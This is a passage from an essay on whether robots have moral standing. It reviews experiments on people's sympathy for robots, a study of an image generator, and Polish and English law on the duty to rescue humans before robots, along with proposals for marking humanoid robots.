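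Later research also finds that robots' displays of emotion strongly affect people. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes the doctoral thesis that Marieke Wieringa defended there in 2024. She found that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that simulates distress. They know that robots cannot feel pain, but a pitiful sound or a trembling arm makes them slightly more inclined to believe that the robot does. Wieringa warned that companies might learn to make money from this.

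In a larger experiment from the Sentience Institute, *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences*, 1,163 participants evaluated 30,238 profiles of artificial entities, which varied at random on 11 features. All 11 affected how wrong participants thought it would be to harm the entity. The abilities to express emotion and to make moral judgements mattered most, ahead of a human-like body. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), 201 participants watched someone mistreat one of three robots (a many-legged "Spider", a two-legged "Twofoot" or a "Humanoid"), then answered questions about their anger and their moral reasoning.

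Anger, guilt and judgements about harm are evidence of whether people think a robot matters morally, but much weaker evidence of whether they would put it before a human. Someone can be furious at a man for kicking a robot and still leave the robot in a burning building without hesitating.

IO+'s *A 'sweet' robot?*, an article about Nijssen's dissertation, reports that adults were more inclined to save a robot that looked human. But when their own lives needed saving, the robot's human appearance made them distrust it.

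### Ten pictures by a machine

None of these results shows whether interacting with a machine changes the moral standing people give it. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* tested this with an image generator. The researchers first asked 45 people to guess whether humans or machines had made a set of images, and kept the ten that divided opinion most.

In the first main study, 140 people put prices on the ten pictures. They also rated the program's mind, some before seeing its pictures and some afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 4, those who rated it first gave its capacity for experiences such as happiness an average of 0.25, and those who had already seen the pictures gave it 0.42. The difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

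The second study, with 263 people, tested something closer to Coeckelbergh's idea that a robot can gain standing because other people value it. Participants saw how much others had supposedly valued the pictures. For some participants, the researchers had tripled the real figures or cut them to a third. All participants answered questions such as whether the program deserved protection or could have rights, one group before seeing any pictures and the others afterwards. The average score was 1.17 out of 4 and did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who saw the inflated figures even rated the program's agency lower than those who had rated it before seeing any pictures.

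The experiment is a weak test of either philosopher's view, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Looking at ten pictures does little to establish a relationship, and the result may not apply to social robots. A high price is also a poor proxy for attachment, since an investor can pay a fortune for a painting without being attached to it. The first study had only enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one.

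In the first study, people who answered questions about the program's mind before pricing its pictures valued them at about $2,100 on average, against about $3,200 for those who priced them first. The researchers suggest that thinking about the program's lack of a mind made its work seem less valuable. If so, beliefs about what a thing is can change how people respond to it, as Sætra argued. Gunkel claims that the response comes first. One result about picture prices cannot refute that, but the study found no significant effect in the other direction, from seeing the pictures to the moral standing people gave the program.

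### When reluctance is a mistake

Suppose a participant has lived with a robot for years. She knows it feels nothing, but she would still let the group die rather than destroy it. Most people would say she is making a terrible mistake.

It is harder for a relationalist to call the woman's reluctance an error. If attachment helps to create standing, her reluctance is part of what gives the robot its standing, so it cannot simply be a mistake. To show that it is one, the relationalist must appeal to something other than attachment, such as what the people in the group would lose by dying.

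A relationalist could distinguish reluctance from refusal. A shepherd whose old dog has turned on a child must shoot the dog if nothing else will stop it. He ought to find this hard, and his neighbours would think less of him if he did not. In the same way, the woman may be right to hesitate but wrong to refuse. This seems the best reply for a relationalist, since it takes her attachment seriously without letting it decide who lives. But the claim that she must not refuse needs some support other than her ties, because everyone in the group is a stranger to her.

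The experiment is also a problem for anyone who would settle the choice between saving a human and saving a robot by agreement. Participants were generally more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, which fits a public rule that humans come first. But a short story was enough to weaken that preference, and companies that sell robots can use such stories in their advertising. People who want to keep the rule will need reasons for it that still convince them after they have read that advertising.

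### The duty to help in Polish law

Mamak called the findings of Nijssen and her colleagues "alarming", because someone who lets people die to spare a robot may be committing a crime. He argues that the law already ranks humans above robots, whatever the theories of moral standing imply.

He first cites the right to life in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but finds Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights more informative about such choices. Article 2 forbids intentional killing, except for the death penalty. It allows force that causes a death only if the force was absolutely necessary for certain purposes, such as defending a person from unlawful violence or making a lawful arrest. Saving a robot is not one of these purposes, so Article 2 would not excuse a rescuer who shook the man off the ladder to reach the robot.

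However, the Convention binds states and does not itself make a bystander a criminal. Whether a rescuer may legally leave the man behind depends on national law.

Mamak uses Poland as his example. Under Article 162 of the Polish Criminal Code, anyone who fails to help a person in immediate danger of death or grievous bodily harm can go to prison for up to three years. But a bystander commits no crime if helping would expose him or another person to the same kind of danger, if the help requires a medical procedure, or if a responsible person or institution can provide it promptly.

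The duty protects only human beings. Nobody commits this crime by watching an animal die or a robot burn, although Mamak accepts that watching an animal die may be morally corrupt. The exception for danger also applies only to danger to humans. Mamak imagines a person on fire and a witness wearing an expensive coat, the only thing nearby that could smother the flames. The witness must use the coat, even though this will ruin it. Article 162 treats a robot the same way as the coat, so loving a robot does not excuse its owner from sacrificing it to save a person.

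A neighbour who reached the landing in the burning block of flats before the firefighters would therefore have to help the man if the stairs were still safe. The widow commits no crime by staying on the pavement, because going back in would endanger her and the firefighters are there to help.

Mamak goes slightly too far when he writes that a person who *hesitates* to sacrifice a robot commits a crime. Article 162 punishes people for not helping, and someone who hesitates for a few seconds but sacrifices the robot in time has still helped.

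The law also distinguishes between the three individuals in the experiment differently than the participants did. Sacrificing the human to save the group would normally be an intentional killing, and Article 2 has no exception for saving a larger number. Sacrificing either robot would at most damage someone's property, and in Poland Article 162 would require the participant to do it. The participants' willingness to sacrifice a robot varied with its appearance and story, but neither matters under Article 162.

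### A neighbour in England

English law has no general duty to rescue. A stranger who watches a child drown in a shallow pond commits no crime, even if he could save her by getting his shoes wet. But parents must protect their children, and someone who has accidentally created a danger must try to deal with it. A job can also create a duty to act. In 1902, an English court convicted a level-crossing keeper of manslaughter because he had left the gate open and a train had killed a man on a cart.

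So a neighbour who stepped over the unconscious man and carried out the robot would probably commit no offence in London, but could go to prison in Warsaw. The firefighter would be more likely to be prosecuted, even in London, because rescuing people is his job. Most American states, like England, impose no general duty to rescue. Mamak says that the zoo worker in Cincinnati might have been liable if he had spared the gorilla, but that would probably depend on his duties as an employee.

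Under English law, the neighbour could just as lawfully leave the man to save a suitcase, so his freedom to save the robot does not imply that the law puts robots on a level with people. If he shook the man off the ladder, English law would treat this as a homicide. The two legal systems treat killing alike and differ only in whether they punish people who fail to help.

### Mistaking a robot for a person

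Criminal law takes account of what people believed at the time. Mamak gives the example of witnesses who pass a man having a heart attack on a park bench and commit no crime because they don't realise he needs help. A witness who cannot swim also commits no crime if she lets a child drown because she thinks she would drown too, even if the water is only one metre deep.

The same principle protects a rescuer who mistakes a robot for a human. Suppose the widow's robot looks like an elderly woman and is lying under a fallen beam. The neighbour could drag the man clear only by moving the beam, which would crush the robot. He takes the robot for a person and leaves the beam alone, and the man dies. The neighbour has committed no crime, because he believed that helping the man would endanger someone else. Yet the law was supposed to prevent a human from dying for the sake of a machine.

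People could also make the opposite mistake. In a city where lifelike robots sometimes break down on the pavement, a passer-by might take an unconscious man for a robot and walk on. If he really believed this, he did not intend to abandon a person. As robots become more lifelike, more people will be able to claim to have made this mistake, and prosecutors will find the claim harder to disprove. But Mamak notes that a man who attacks a robot he believes is human could be guilty of attempting to attack a human.

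Mamak sees a practical problem for Danaher, who thinks that people should treat robots like the beings they resemble in behaviour. Danaher was writing about moral rights, but if a legal system adopted his rule, a robot that behaved like a person would be protected like a person, while the criminal law still required people to sacrifice it. Mamak grants that Danaher's argument is coherent. The conflict shows only that a rescuer cannot follow both Danaher's rule and present law, not which of them should change.

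### Lights on robots and signals to cars

Joanna Bryson recommended that robots not have a deceptive appearance at all. Danaher thought that no legal or moral rule could restrain the urge to build lifelike machines, and Gunkel doubted that anyone could enforce Bryson's advice. Mamak agrees that a general ban is unrealistic. He compares lifelike robots to knives, which people can misuse but are too useful to ban. He makes two smaller proposals, both of which assume that society wants to keep human life as its highest value.

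Under the first rule, people should be able to recognise a humanoid robot at a glance and from a distance, perhaps by a light or by something sticking out of its head. A driver whose brakes have failed could then tell which of two figures is the human and avoid that one. Mamak would allow the rule to cover only certain places, such as public streets, much as drones must keep away from airports. He would exempt sex robots, because people use them in private and a visible mark might spoil the experience.

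Under the second proposal, robots would also identify themselves to other machines, especially self-driving cars, perhaps with a signal that people cannot perceive. Mamak notes that a temperature sensor might help machines tell robots from people, since a robot need not be as warm as a human body. He also suggests that engineers should not train cars to recognise people by appearance alone.

The first proposal would help the neighbour who mistook the robot for an old woman, but it would do much less about the reluctance that alarmed Mamak. Participants in the experiment knew they were deciding about a robot, and some still would not sacrifice it. The widow knows her companion is a robot, and a light on its head would not make her love it less. Mamak offers people like her only the advice that we should sacrifice robots "no matter how cute and human-like those robots may be". Limiting the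 marks to public streets would also exclude private homes, where people form their strongest attachments to robots and where many fires start.

The signal to cars needs a safeguard that Mamak does not discuss. If a car treats anything that sends the signal as a robot, it endangers a child holding a robot's hand and anyone who picks up a lost transmitter. A car should therefore stop protecting a figure only if its other sensors also indicate a robot, and should treat doubtful cases as human. Wrongly sparing a robot usually does much less harm than wrongly hitting a person, unless the car swerves into somebody else to avoid the robot.

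Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which the original 2024 text scheduled to apply from August 2026, contains a related rule meant to prevent deception in conversation. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This could cover the widow's robot when it talks to a visitor. But the article does not mention signals to cars, and a spoken sentence or a notice on a screen might be enough to comply. Neither would help a driver fifty metres away in the kind of emergency where Mamak wants to prevent mistakes.

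### Why the legal ranking is not enough

Mamak says that humans come first "for now", without claiming that this is the true ranking of humans and robots. He adds that lawmakers can in theory do almost anything, and mentions the story that Caligula made his horse a consul. The story is probably false, but legal systems have given rights to ships and corporations because this was useful. A parliament could give robots rights for equally practical reasons, even if nobody believed that a robot can be wronged.

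The law also leaves many moral wrongs unpunished. It does not require anyone to rescue a drowning dog, partly because legislators are reluctant to punish people for doing nothing. So the lack of a legal duty to rescue robots is no evidence that robots lack moral standing. The man on the landing has the same moral worth in London as in Warsaw, although only Polish law would require his neighbour to help him.

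A rescuer still has good moral reasons to follow the law. Nobody can work out a theory of moral standing during a fire, and people are safer if they can rely on strangers to save humans first. But these are reasons for having a clear rule, and they would also support one that put some robots first, unless there is a further reason to give humans priority.

Suppose a parliament ordered rescuers to save registered companion robots before homeless people. Most of us would say the law was wrong about who matters, and would want firefighters to disobey it. A relationalist who thinks moral status is entirely what a society declares it to be could not say the law was wrong about who matters, at least once most people had accepted it.
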